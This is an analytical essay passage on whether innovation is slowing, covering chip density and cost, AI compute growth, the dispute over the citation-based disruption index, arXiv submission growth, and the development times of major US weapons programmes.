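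The dispute affects what to expect from AI that does research. As the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out, if Bloom is right, the remedy for slow growth is more researchers, and AI could supply them. (Nathan Goldschlag, one of Fort's co-authors, works at the group.) If the bottleneck lies in markets, extra ideas would help less. Even if Bloom is right, doubling research effort once would offset only about 13 years of falling research productivity, so AI would have to keep adding researchers.

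### Chips in 2025–26

Bloom's figures end in 2014, and density has grown more slowly since then. TSMC began volume production of its "2-nanometre" chips (a marketing label, not a measurement) in late 2025. It said they were about 15 percent denser, for a typical mix of circuits, than chips made with the improved 3-nanometre process it had introduced about two years earlier. Moore's law would have required a 100 percent gain. A 15 percent gain in two years is about 7 percent a year, a fifth of the old rate. If that step is typical, which it may not be, research productivity measured by density has fallen another fivefold, even if research staff has not grown.

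Transistors have also stopped getting much cheaper. Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, showed at an industry conference in 2023 that the cost per transistor had been roughly flat for about a decade. TSMC does not publish its prices, but the trade press has reported about $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer and $30,000 for a 2-nanometre one. At those prices, a 2-nanometre wafer with 15 percent more transistors would cost 50 percent more, or about 30 percent more per transistor.

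AI chips have improved much faster than this because their designers found other sources of speed. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2023 that the company's chips had become about 1,000 times faster at AI calculations in ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 to storing numbers with fewer digits, 12.5 to specialised instructions, 2 to skipping unnecessary calculations, and only 2.5 to better manufacturing. Some of these gains can't be repeated for long, because a chip that has gone from 32 bits per number to 4 has few bits left to remove.

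Nvidia has also used more silicon. Its H100 chip of 2022 had 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. Its Blackwell chip of 2024, made with a version of the same process, had 104 billion on each of two pieces joined in one package. The total number of transistors more than doubled in two years, in line with Moore's law, but the number on each piece rose only 30 percent.

### Better chips and more chips

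The computing power available for AI has grown faster than the chips have improved. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. At that pace, roughly half of all the AI computing power ever sold is less than nine months old. Growth was about sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chip, Rubin.

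The performance of the largest AI computing clusters also doubled every nine months, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) splits this growth into increases in the number of chips and in the power of each. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s.

| | Growth in computing power | From more chips | From better chips |
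|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, per year | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.6× |
| TPU shipments, second to third quarter of 2026 | 2× | 1.65× | 1.2× |

The two sources contributed equally to growth in the supercomputers, while the larger number of chips accounted for most of the growth in TPU shipments. One supplier's results in one quarter are weak evidence about the industry. New generations can also replace old ones quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell model, already accounts for most of the AI computing power the company sells.

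Even the gain per chip overstates technical progress, because a newer chip usually costs more and uses more electricity. The performance of the leading supercomputers grew 2.5-fold every year, while their hardware cost and power needs both doubled. Computing power per dollar and per watt therefore improved by about a quarter a year, a respectable rate but slower than Moore's law in its best decades. The rest of the growth came from buyers spending more on hardware and using more electricity.

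It is uncertain how long spending on AI chips can keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that it is tens of billions of dollars a quarter, and that all the chips it tracks draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. If spending starts at $50 billion a quarter and doubles every year, it will reach $6.4 trillion a year after five years, about a fifth of American GDP. Well before then, either chips will have to improve faster per dollar or the supply of computing power will have to grow more slowly.

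## Scientific papers and patents

Progress in chips can be measured in transistors, but science as a whole has no natural unit. Researchers studying whether discovery is slowing have often relied on citations, which every field uses and large databases record. The best-known result is that the average "disruptiveness" of scientific papers fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010. Most of that fall seems to come from missing data in old records. Some of it may be real, but even the real part is poor evidence about the inventions that decide national power.

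### How the CD index works

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the CD index in 2017 to measure whether an invention makes earlier work obsolete ("disruptive") or builds on it ("consolidating"). After a disruptive paper, the reasoning goes, later authors cite it and stop citing the work it drew on. After a consolidating one, they cite both. The score runs from −1 to 1:

**CD = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)**

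Of the later papers counted, usually those from the next five years, *n_i* cite the paper in question but none of its references, *n_j* cite both it and at least one of its references, and *n_k* cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

Suppose a paper lists three earlier works. Over the next five years, 5 papers cite it but none of those works, 2 cite both it and one of those works, and 3 cite only the earlier works. Its score is (5 − 2) / (5 + 2 + 3) = 0.3. If all 7 papers that cite it had also cited its references, the score would be (0 − 7) / 10 = −0.7.

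James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which gave chemists a practical way to calculate how electrons behave in matter, scores −0.22. Both led to Nobel prizes, so a low score doesn't mean a paper was unimportant.

If the database has lost the first paper's reference list, the 2 papers that cited it along with an earlier work now appear to cite it alone. The 3 that cited only the earlier works are no longer counted, because nothing connects them to it. The score becomes 7 / 7 = 1, the maximum. Any paper recorded without references therefore looks perfectly disruptive after a single citation, since 1 / 1 is also 1.

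### A steep fall since 1945

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in a 2023 Nature study. Their main data on papers came from Web of Science, a subscription database. The average score for papers fell between 1945 and 2010, from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. The average for American patents fell between 1980 and 2010, from 0.30 to 0.06 in computing and communications and from 0.38 to 0.03 in drugs and medicine. They attributed the trend partly to scientists' reliance on a narrower range of earlier work.

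They also looked for the trend in language, which doesn't depend on reference lists. Verbs such as "produce" and "determine" in titles gave way to verbs such as "improve" and "enhance", and the number of distinct words fell relative to the total. The second finding is weaker because words repeat more in larger collections of text, so growth in the number of papers probably explains part of the decline.

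Even at face value, these results fit the stagnation thesis badly. Papers' scores fell fastest in the first decades after 1945, when innovation was healthy according to the thesis. The number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant while the total grew enormously. In the terms used for chips, progress per year held steady while progress per paper fell.

The study travelled far. The Economist notes that its findings reached Congressional hearings and speeches by White House officials.

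### Records without references

Vincent Holst, a doctoral student at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, noticed a mistake in one of the study's charts. A bug in the plotting software had left the highest scores out of the histograms, although Park and his co-authors had included those scores in their averages. The corrected histograms in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) show 972,161 more papers and 142,362 more patents, all with a score of exactly 1.

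Most of the patents in this group had no references in the database. The researchers checked the original documents for random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents whose reference lists were empty in the database, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. Such faulty records are most common in the early years, so the average score falls as record-keeping improves. When Holst and his colleagues removed everything that scored 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

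These entries make up about 4.3 percent of the Web of Science papers, and since each scores 1, they add about 0.043 to the overall average. In their reply to the critique, Park and his co-authors put the average score at 0.040. If both figures describe the same set of papers, the other papers average roughly zero.

Holst and his colleagues also reran a test from the 2023 study that shuffles citations at random but keeps each paper's number of references and citations. A shuffled network can't contain a trend in scientific creativity, but its average score fell almost exactly as the real network's did. A paper with no recorded references still has none after shuffling, so it still scores 1.

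Nature published the critique on 12 August 2026, almost three years after Holst's team submitted it. Its new title was more cautious, saying that flaws in the data "can partially drive" the measured decline. The university's announcement was bolder. VUB (2026) quotes Vincent Ginis, who led the research, as saying that almost the entire decline disappears once the errors are corrected. He adds that this doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking, only that the earlier conclusion is unreliable.

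### The reply, and two databases

Park, Leahey and Funk answered in the same issue. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park teaches, they used the critics' dataset, exclusions and statistical model and still found a large decline. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025), an earlier version of the reply, gives the figures. With the critics' adjustment for empty reference lists, the predicted score falls by 0.082 for papers from 1945 to 2010 and by 0.155 for patents from 1980 to 2010.

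A fall of 0.082 is only about a fifth of the original one, which was 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences. The comparison is rough, because the model also adjusts for such things as the length of reference lists. Both sides can be right about papers, because most of the decline has gone, as the critics say, but some remains, as the original authors say. With more than 20 million papers, even a tiny change would be statistically significant, so the size of the change matters more than its statistical significance.

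Park and colleagues argue that 0.082 is large because it is close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). But the scale runs from −1 to 1, so a gap of only 0.09 suggests that the index is weak at identifying great science.

Park and his co-authors have a stronger complaint about the data. Web of Science isn't openly available, so Holst's team relied partly on SciSciNet, a free alternative. In SciSciNet, 23.1 percent of works score 1, against 4.3 percent in Web of Science. INSEAD says that one in five works in the critics' sample wasn't research but editorials, obituaries, book reviews and children's books, which often cite nothing. The 93 percent figure also comes from SciSciNet. Park's team found 48 of the 100 sampled papers in Web of Science, where 45 had their references properly recorded. The team had excluded the other three from the 2023 study, two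 because they weren't in English and one because it wasn't a research article.

This means the sample of 100 papers can't show that Web of Science has the same fault. But the 972,161 papers come from Web of Science scores that Park's team had posted online, and removing them flattens the trend there too. The posted data didn't show which of those papers had empty reference lists, so the critics had to remove every paper that scored 1, including any that deserved that score. Holst told The Economist that his team had reconstructed the original use of Web of Science and that the critique holds. Funk replied by email that Holst's team had done the reconstruction improperly. Outsiders can't easily settle this without access to the database.

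Park and his co-authors also object on principle to discarding works without references. Several founding patents of biotechnology cite no earlier patents, including the one on a genetically engineered bacterium that led to the Supreme Court case *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*. This is a good reason to check such records individually but not to keep them all, since 98 of the 100 patents in the critics' sample turned out to cite earlier work.

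### Patents issued before 1976

The case against the patent result is clearer, because anyone can inspect American patents. The database that the 2023 study used begins in 1976, and the study ignored citations to older patents. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*, give the example of patent 4,181,011, issued in 1980. It cites 13 patents from 1958 to 1974, but the study's data include none of them, so it would get the highest disruptiveness score, 1, as soon as one later patent cited it. By contrast, the data include all 11 citations made by a patent from 2003, because the oldest patent it cites is from 1987.

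When the three economists restored the missing citations, the average score for 1980 dropped from 0.39 to 0.09, while the average for 2010 stayed at 0.05. This shrank the decline between those years from 0.34 to 0.04, so the cutoff had produced 88 percent of the original decline. To confirm the cause, they moved the cutoff to 1986 by ignoring citations to earlier patents, and scores fell steeply just after 1986. With a 1996 cutoff, the same drop appeared a decade later. An earlier version of their paper, *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, reports that 38 percent of the patents issued in 1980 had no references in the truncated data, compared with less than 2 percent in the full data.

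The table compares the estimates, all as falls in the average score.

| Method | Papers, 1945–2010 | Patents, 1980–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 study's method | 0.36 (physical sciences), 0.48 (social sciences) | 0.34 |
| Park and colleagues, with the critics' adjustment | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Macher and colleagues, with old citations restored | not studied | 0.04 |

The two corrected figures for patents differ partly because an adjustment for empty reference lists corrects only the patents that lost every reference. A 1980 patent that kept two of its 13 references still scores too high after the adjustment. The 0.04 figure seems the better estimate.

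Macher and his co-authors also corrected for a change in the law. Since around 2000 the patent office has published most applications 18 months after filing, so inventors often cite an application instead of the patent it later becomes. Once they counted those citations, the average disruption score was roughly stable after 2005. The number of highly disruptive patents more than doubled between 1980 and 2016, with most of the rise after 2008. Their share of all patents still fell, because the patent office was granting nearly five times as many patents a year by 2016 as in 1980.

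This correction probably affects the results for papers too. The 2023 study found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed constant, but its count includes the false scores of 1, which are most common in the early years. Without those scores, the number of highly disruptive papers may have risen.

### Longer reference lists

Missing references make old papers look too disruptive. A separate problem makes new ones look less so. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025), the researchers rewrite the formula as

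**CD = [(n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j)] / (1 + R), where R = n_k / (n_i + n_j).**

The part in square brackets compares the number of papers that cite the work but not its references with the number that cite both. *R* measures how often papers cite the references but not the work, and it tends to grow as reference lists get longer. The average article in Nature had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020.

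For the invented paper, with 5, 2 and 3 later papers, the part in brackets and *R* are both 3/7, and the score is 0.3. If later authors write longer reference lists and *n_k* rises from 3 to 13, the score halves to 3/20 = 0.15, even though the paper's influence on those who cite it hasn't changed. Citing a famous work can also lower a paper's score, because thousands of unrelated papers cite that work too.

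Petersen and his colleagues tested how the length of reference lists relates to disruptiveness scores in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which in 2011–15 published ordinary articles alongside a longer online format that was otherwise nearly the same. Longer reference lists went with lower scores there too. After adjusting for this in 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, they found that disruptiveness rose very slightly from 2005 to 2015, which they consider too small a change to matter for policy.

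The period they studied begins after most of the original decline, so their result can't explain the fall before 1995. They also left out papers with fewer than 10 references, which removes faulty records but might remove some original work. A 2025 study of 41 million papers further limits how much their formula can explain. It found that the share with a score above zero fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020. Whether a score is positive depends only on whether *n_i* exceeds *n_j*, so a larger *n_k* can't have caused this fall. Longer reference lists make it more likely that an author who cites a paper also cites one of its sources, and missing references inflate the early share, but neither effect has an agreed size.

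### An inventory of 105 studies

The same two groups of researchers also disagree about how much other evidence there is. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the question, most of which report a decline. Its five authors, who include Park, Leahey and Funk, searched among 1,587 works that cite four articles on the index. They included studies that mention a trend only in passing, which should reduce the effect of the bias toward publishing striking results.

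INSEAD describes these as "more than 100 independent studies", which overstates their independence. Entry 87 is Park, Leahey and Funk's reply to Holst. Many other entries apply the same index to a few overlapping databases, so a fault in the index or in old records would affect dozens of them.

The entries that don't use citations matter more. One analyses the text of American patents and finds that their average disruptive potential had fallen by 2010 to about a quarter of its peak. Others measure how quickly firms displace one another in their markets. Some of the rest may have the same flaw as the truncated patent data. A study of car models from 2014 to 2023 finds the earlier ones more disruptive, and a study of mobile phones finds that each company's first products scored highest. But the first cars in a dataset have no predecessors in it, much as patents from 1980 had few, and this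 could produce a decline where none exists.

The evidence suggests that the average paper or patent is somewhat less disruptive than in the mid-twentieth century, but the decline is much smaller than the 2023 study reported. The average seems to have changed little since about 2000.

### More papers, and AI's part in them

Almost all of these series end by 2020, and many end in 2010. The index uses five years of later citations, so nobody can properly score a paper from 2026 until 2031. The measure may work less well by then, because the number of papers is growing fast.

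arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. It received 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the server's announcement of a new limit. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The Insider (2026) reports that submissions to the section on artificial intelligence grew more than sixfold in those two years. Much of the growth is very recent: Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) counts 270,685 submissions from January to September 2026, only 30 percent more than in the same months of 2025.

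arXiv's moderators are volunteers, and they report more thin papers and more single studies that authors have split into several. Since 1 October each person may submit two papers a month, and rejected papers count toward the limit. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors sends many poor papers. The limit didn't reduce the total. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. A joint paper uses up only the allowance of the co-author who uploads it, so a team of five can still submit ten papers a month.

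Prachee Avasthi objects in a 2026 post on her blog that the limit ties the growth of the scientific record to moderators' time instead of to how much science people are doing. Her point also applies to anyone who measures research by counting papers, because if the limit starts to bind, the count will flatten for reasons unrelated to discovery.

Some apparent surges in papers are counting errors. In *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026), the mathematician Peter Woit first reported that submissions in high-energy theoretical physics had risen from 780 in December 2024 to 1,192 a year later. A reader pointed out that his search had sorted papers by the date of their latest revision. By original submission date, the count rose from 815 to 855.

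Publishing many more papers lowers the average disruption score even if the number of breakthroughs stays the same. If a field publishes 1,000 papers a year and 50 are highly disruptive, their share is 5 percent. If AI tools raise the total to 4,000 and the number of disruptive papers stays at 50, the share drops to 1.25 percent. AI can also raise scores artificially. If a chatbot invents a paper's whole reference list, no other paper is likely to cite those references, so the paper scores 1 with its first citation. Dietterich lists invented references among the signs of unchecked AI text.

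The best evidence on how AI affects the range of research comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (Nature, January 2026). They studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Using a language model trained to classify titles and abstracts, they identified 310,957 papers (0.75 percent) that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and began leading projects 1.37 years earlier.

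To measure the range of topics, the researchers used software that maps papers on similar subjects to nearby points, then compared how widely batches of AI papers and batches of other papers spread out. The AI papers covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics, and the pattern held in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. The researchers think this is because AI-assisted work concentrates where data are plentiful. Papers citing AI work were also 22 percent less likely to engage with one another.

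AI papers were under 1 percent of the total, so their 4.63 percent narrower spread can have changed the overall range of science very little so far. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, which would explain some of AI users' higher output, although the gap remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers. Most of the AI in the study was older machine learning, not chatbots. The narrowing could grow as use spreads, or reverse if newer systems can work on problems with little data.

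### Whether citations can measure strategic innovation

The average CD index counts every paper equally, whatever its field. The inventory of 105 studies includes separate analyses of radiology, pharmacy and craniofacial surgery, which hardly affect the balance of power. A fall in the average could come entirely from fields like these, or entirely from physics, materials science and computing. In the 2023 study, the fall was similar across broad fields, but those fields are far wider than the few subjects that decide military strength.

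The inventory has two conflicting results for AI, the supposed exception. One study finds that AI research papers became more disruptive after 2014, while another finds that AI patents became less disruptive over the two decades to 2020 in nearly every branch of the field. The results may differ because companies patent improvements to methods that researchers have already published. Neither study covers the period since ChatGPT's release. Hao and colleagues left out computer science, the field that develops AI. The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 are a few papers among hundreds of thousands, so they will barely change an average, however important they are.

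The average also combines every country's work, so it can't show one country gaining on another. China's growing share of the world's papers could change the balance of research power without changing the index.

Citations are least useful for measuring innovation in fields where important work is kept secret. In 1940 American physicists agreed to stop publishing their work on nuclear fission. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked for new fission results in foreign journals and found almost none. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to tell Stalin.

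## Large US weapons programmes

Pentagon schedules measure strategic innovation more directly than citations do, because they show how long the United States takes to turn a plan for a weapon into something troops can use. In 2026, Congress's auditors expected major programmes to take just over 12 years on average, while a study published that spring found that programmes begun since 2010 had taken about five. The two figures cover different programmes, and neither shows whether the Pentagon has become faster or slower.

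### From formal start to first use

A major defense acquisition program (MDAP) is generally a program that the Defense Department expects to cost more than $1 billion in research and development, or more than $4.5 billion in purchases, in 2024 dollars. The department approves it in stages. After milestone A, contractors refine the technology and build prototypes. Milestone B is usually the program's formal start, when officials set the budget and schedule and full engineering work begins. After milestone C, the contractor builds a small number of units for military crews to test under realistic conditions.

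A programme reaches initial operational capability (IOC) when some units have the weapon and can use and maintain it. Full-rate production often comes later. Some programmes skip milestone B and start at C. Many of these are upgrades or variants of existing systems, according to Dwyer (2020), in *Understanding Acquisition Speed for the Defense Department's Costliest and Most Complex Programs*.

Analysts measure a programme's speed as the time from its formal start to initial operational capability (IOC). Officials can shorten this measured time by doing more of the development before the formal start or by promising less for the first version.

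### The 2026 assessment

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews the costliest weapons programmes every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 programmes on which the Defense Department plans to spend over $2.4 trillion. Of these, 75 are major defence acquisition programmes (MDAPs), 23 use a faster route called the middle tier, which should take no more than five years, and six have not formally started.

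The average expected time from programme start to initial operational capability (IOC) for major defence acquisition programmes (MDAPs) has risen to just over 12 years. This average excludes six programmes that have no new IOC date, mostly because long delays have forced their managers to redo the schedule. Including them would probably raise the average.

The 43 programmes that had reached initial operational capability (IOC) took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 had not reached it and had a planned average of 149 months. The remaining 15 had no IOC date or a classified one. The average for all 60 programmes with dates is about 137 months, or 11.4 years, so the headline figure seems to describe the unfinished ones.

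Planned dates also tend to slip. GAO found that eight programmes had kept roughly the same IOC date over the past year but postponed tests or production decisions that must come first. The Navy's new ballistic missile submarine, the Columbia class, is officially six months late for IOC, but the Navy estimates that the first boat is at least 18 months behind its contract schedule. Sometimes a date moves earlier because the programme has reduced its goal. The Navy had planned to field an improved lightweight torpedo in March 2033. In 2025 it postponed the new propulsion system to a later version, and it now expects the first version by early 2031.

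The middle tier has not reliably solved the problem. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with technology that wasn't ready. The F-15EX, a new version of a 1970s fighter, used mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. The Army's augmented-reality headset has done much worse. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that soldiers still have no usable version after three attempts in eight years, and that nearly 10,000 headsets are going into storage.

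### Thirteen years on a GPS control system

A GPS receiver works out its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. The signals travel 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so if a satellite's clock is wrong by ten billionths, the receiver misjudges its distance from that satellite by three metres. A control system on the ground therefore has to track the satellites' clocks and send corrections.

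In 2012 the Air Force began full development of the Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX) to replace that control system. OCX was mostly software, and Raytheon was the main contractor. It was meant to improve security and give operators fuller control of M-code, an encrypted military signal that is harder to jam. Raytheon delivered the first part, for launching and testing new satellites, in 2017.

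The Space Force, which had taken over the programme, accepted the rest in July 2025, but only by waiving some requirements. OCX still could not keep GPS time accurately enough without the old system. Testers then found more faults when they tried functions that nobody had tested before, such as moving satellites in orbit, and when they connected OCX to the rest of GPS.

That autumn the Space Force compared finishing OCX with upgrading the old system to do the same job, and judged that finishing OCX carried much more schedule risk. In April 2026, after more than 13 years and $7 billion, it cancelled OCX and chose to upgrade the old system instead.

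Programme officials blame technical problems, poor systems engineering and the contractor. GAO puts more weight on the decision to lock in the requirements at the start, and it warned in 2019 that the programme was neglecting user feedback. None of these explanations involves a shortage of inventions. Satellites that can broadcast M-code have been in orbit since 2005, but the software to control them fully came late.

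A proven design doesn't guarantee speed either. The Navy based its Constellation frigate on an Italian ship to save time, then changed the design so much that its estimated weight grew by more than 1,100 tonnes. Three years after construction began, the basic working design was only 87 percent complete. In November 2025 the Navy cut its order from 20 ships to two, and by the following spring it was considering cancelling those as well. It now plans a different frigate based on a Coast Guard cutter. Measuring development time from the start of that new programme understates how long the Navy has been looking for a good small warship.

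### Two studies that find no slowdown

In *Acquisition Cycle Time*, a 2016 paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Tate sorted about 100 programmes and parts of programmes by the year in which they reached initial operational capability. The median time was about eight years, with no trend since the late 1980s for aircraft, ships, ground vehicles or space systems. Times rose only among the programmes with the largest procurement costs, and Tate suggests that these famous cases created the impression of a general slowdown.

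The costliest US weapons programmes include stealth aircraft, submarines and missile defences, which probably affect the balance of power more than dozens of cheaper programmes.

Tate was surprised that the time programmes took had stayed flat, because weapons had become far more complex. The amount of software in the most software-heavy programmes had grown at least a hundredfold. He explains this by suggesting that design and manufacturing methods improved at about the same pace. He admits that this is partly true by definition, since the Pentagon cancelled programmes that attempted too much, and they never entered the data. The Army began trying to replace its Kiowa scout helicopter in the 1980s and cancelled its latest attempt in 2024, and averages of completed programmes leave out those four decades.

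In *Recent Improvements in Acquisition Speed to Initial Operational Capability*, Antón (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion. He is chief scientist of a university research centre that works for the Pentagon. He compared 24 programmes begun since January 2010 with 104 older ones. The recent programmes took an average of 5.1 years from milestone B or C to initial operational capability, compared with 8.1 years for the older ones. According to a statistical test, chance alone would almost never produce such a gap. He cautions that the groups are small and that the recent programmes may be simpler.

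Some differences between the groups are easy to adjust for but explain little of the gap. A quarter of the recent programmes started at milestone C, compared with a tenth of the older ones. With the older group's mix of starting points, the recent average would be about 5.4 years. The recent group also contains no space programmes, which used to be among the slowest, but leaving them out of the older group lowers its average only to 8.0 years. The larger problem is that Antón excluded every programme that had not yet reached IOC.

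### Why the figures conflict

Suppose that each January from 2010 to 2019, the Pentagon starts one programme that will take 4 years and one that will take 12. The average duration is always 8 years. By the end of 2024, all ten short programmes have finished, but only three of the long ones have (those begun in 2010, 2011 and 2012).

| Status at the end of 2024 | 4-year programmes | 12-year programmes | Average time |
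|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 10 | 3 | (10 × 4 + 3 × 12) / 13 ≈ 5.8 years |
| Unfinished | 0 | 7 | 12 years |
| All | 10 | 10 | 8 years |

The finished programmes average 5.8 years. If programmes in the 2000s followed the same pattern, all of them have now finished and their average is 8 years. An analyst who compared the two averages would report a large improvement although nothing had changed. Someone who looked only at the unfinished programmes would say that the Pentagon takes 12 years. The bias from leaving out unfinished cases is called censoring, and here it disappears only in January 2031, when the last programme finishes.

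Antón's data show signs of this. The Air Force began developing the KC-46 refuelling tanker in 2011 and declared IOC in October 2024, more than 13 years later. His slowest recent programme took 9.5 years, so the tanker can't be in his data with that date. If we add the 17 unfinished programmes in GAO's portfolio to his 24 recent ones, at their planned durations, the average becomes

**(24 × 5.1 + 17 × 12.4) / 41 ≈ 8.1 years,**

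which is the same as his average for older programmes. This is a crude sum, since some of the 17 may have begun before 2010 and the two sources start the clock differently. But it suggests that missing programmes could account for the entire improvement.

GAO's figure is biased in the opposite direction, because slow programmes stay on the list longer and any snapshot contains too many of them. In the example, if the Pentagon starts one 4-year programme and one 12-year programme every year, it has 4 of the short ones and 12 of the long ones in development at any moment. Their average length is (4 × 4 + 12 × 12) / 16 = 10 years, although the average programme started takes 8.

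This can't be the whole explanation, because even the finished programmes in GAO's portfolio took 11 years on average. Finished programmes stay in the portfolio mainly while the Pentagon is still buying or upgrading the weapon, so the portfolio over-represents large ones. GAO also starts counting earlier for some programmes, at milestone A or at the start of middle-tier work. If a weapon spends five years in middle-tier prototyping and then three years between milestone C and IOC, GAO would count eight years and Antón three. One recent programme in his ship category took only 0.8 years. That is too short to build a warship, so either the programme didn't involve building one or most of the work came before its formal start.

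Tate avoided most of the censoring by sorting programmes by the year they finished. In the example, one short and one long programme would finish every year once the flow was steady, and the average would correctly be 8. But his method shows little about recent programmes, and it still leaves out cancelled ones.

Dwyer, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, studied over 200 programmes begun since the early 1960s. She included unfinished programmes only if they had been running for at least five years, because younger ones usually still have optimistic schedules. The average time was 6.9 years, and finished programmes showed no trend, but unfinished ones were scheduled to take longer than finished ones had taken. She concluded that the Pentagon was no slower in general but might have more very slow programmes than before. That seems the best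 reading of the evidence. A better test would be the share of all programmes, including cancelled ones, that reach IOC within eight years of starting, but none of these studies reports it.

### Aircraft since the 1950s

Most of these data begin too late to test whether weapons were developed faster before 1970, but the record for aircraft goes back further. Acquisition Talk's *Did the 5000-series lead to longer cycle time for aircraft development?* quotes Victoria Coleman, then chief scientist of the Air Force. She said that new aircraft took an average of five years from start to initial operational capability between 1945 and 1974, and that the time then grew by about five years per decade.

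The table uses her figures for the F-18, B-2 and F-22, and counts the others from about the time of the first development contract.

| Aircraft | First in service | Years from start | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-86 | 1949 | 4 | Swept wings, for flight near the speed of sound |
| F-4 | 1960 | 6 | Twice the speed of sound, with radar-guided missiles |
| F-111 | 1967 | 6 | Wings that change angle in flight, and radar for flying low in the dark |
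| F-117 | 1983 | 5 | Stealth, a shape and coating that reflect little radar |
| F-18 | 1983 | 11 | Digital flight controls, in one aircraft for air combat and ground attack |
| B-2 | 1997 | 16 | Stealth in a bomber that can cross oceans |
| F-22 | 2005 | 20 | Stealth combined with long supersonic flight |
| F-35 | 2015 | 14 | Stealth, with sensors that merge their data and share it |

Development of the most ambitious aircraft has slowed, but by how much depends on the starting point. The F-22 took 14 years to reach initial operational capability (IOC), counted from its 1991 contract for full development. Some early aircraft were slow too, such as the B-52 bomber, which took nine years. The F-111 reached IOC in about six years, but the Air Force then spent several more correcting its defects.

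Coleman linked the slowdown to Pentagon acquisition rules that took effect in the 1970s. The defence analyst Eric Lofgren replies on his blog, Acquisition Talk, that similar rules had existed since 1962. He puts more blame on the planning and budgeting system that Robert McNamara introduced as defence secretary in the 1960s, and notes that several of the fast, successful aircraft bypassed the normal process.

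The F-117 entered service in the same year as the F-18 but took less than half as long to develop. Its designers borrowed engines and other parts from existing aircraft, and they gave up supersonic speed and an onboard radar for stealth. Tate lists it as an example of getting a new weapon quickly by accepting ordinary or worse performance in everything except one urgent need.

Rules can't be the only cause, because development of civilian aircraft slowed too. Dwyer cites figures from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, showing that commercial aircraft took about four years to develop in 1965 and about seven in recent years. Over the same period, the development time for cars fell from about seven years to two. Complexity seems a better explanation for aircraft, but it doesn't always slow development, since modern cars are also full of software.

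*Aircraft Program Fade-out* (Mehuron and Lewis, 2009), a chart in Air Force Magazine, shows a steady decline in first flights of new Air Force and Navy fixed-wing designs from the 1950s to the 2000s. The Air Force put six new fighters into service between 1954 and 1959, but only two between 1990 and 2020, the F-22 and the F-35. There has been some recovery since. The B-21 bomber first flew in 2023, and two uncrewed fighters flew in 2025, the first about 16 months after its contract.

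### Slower delivery and slower invention

There is fairly strong evidence that the most complex weapons now take longer to deliver. The evidence that invention has slowed is weaker, and people have been wrong about this before.

Some Americans already believed by the late 1950s that military technology had reached a plateau (Lofgren, 2018, *Processes of Weapon Systems Innovation*). In 1971 the economist Frederic Scherer told the Senate that most revolutions in weapons had come in the 1940s and 1950s, and that the programmes of the 1960s had mostly been attempts to solve the difficult problems that remained. Within seven years, American aircraft had used laser-guided bombs to destroy bridges that had survived years of bombing, a stealth prototype had flown and the first GPS satellite was in orbit.

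The belief in a plateau may also have helped cause one. According to Lofgren, McNamara shared this belief, so he demanded thorough analysis on paper before a programme could begin and started few new ones. A fall in the number of new designs can therefore reflect what governments choose to fund as well as what engineers can invent.

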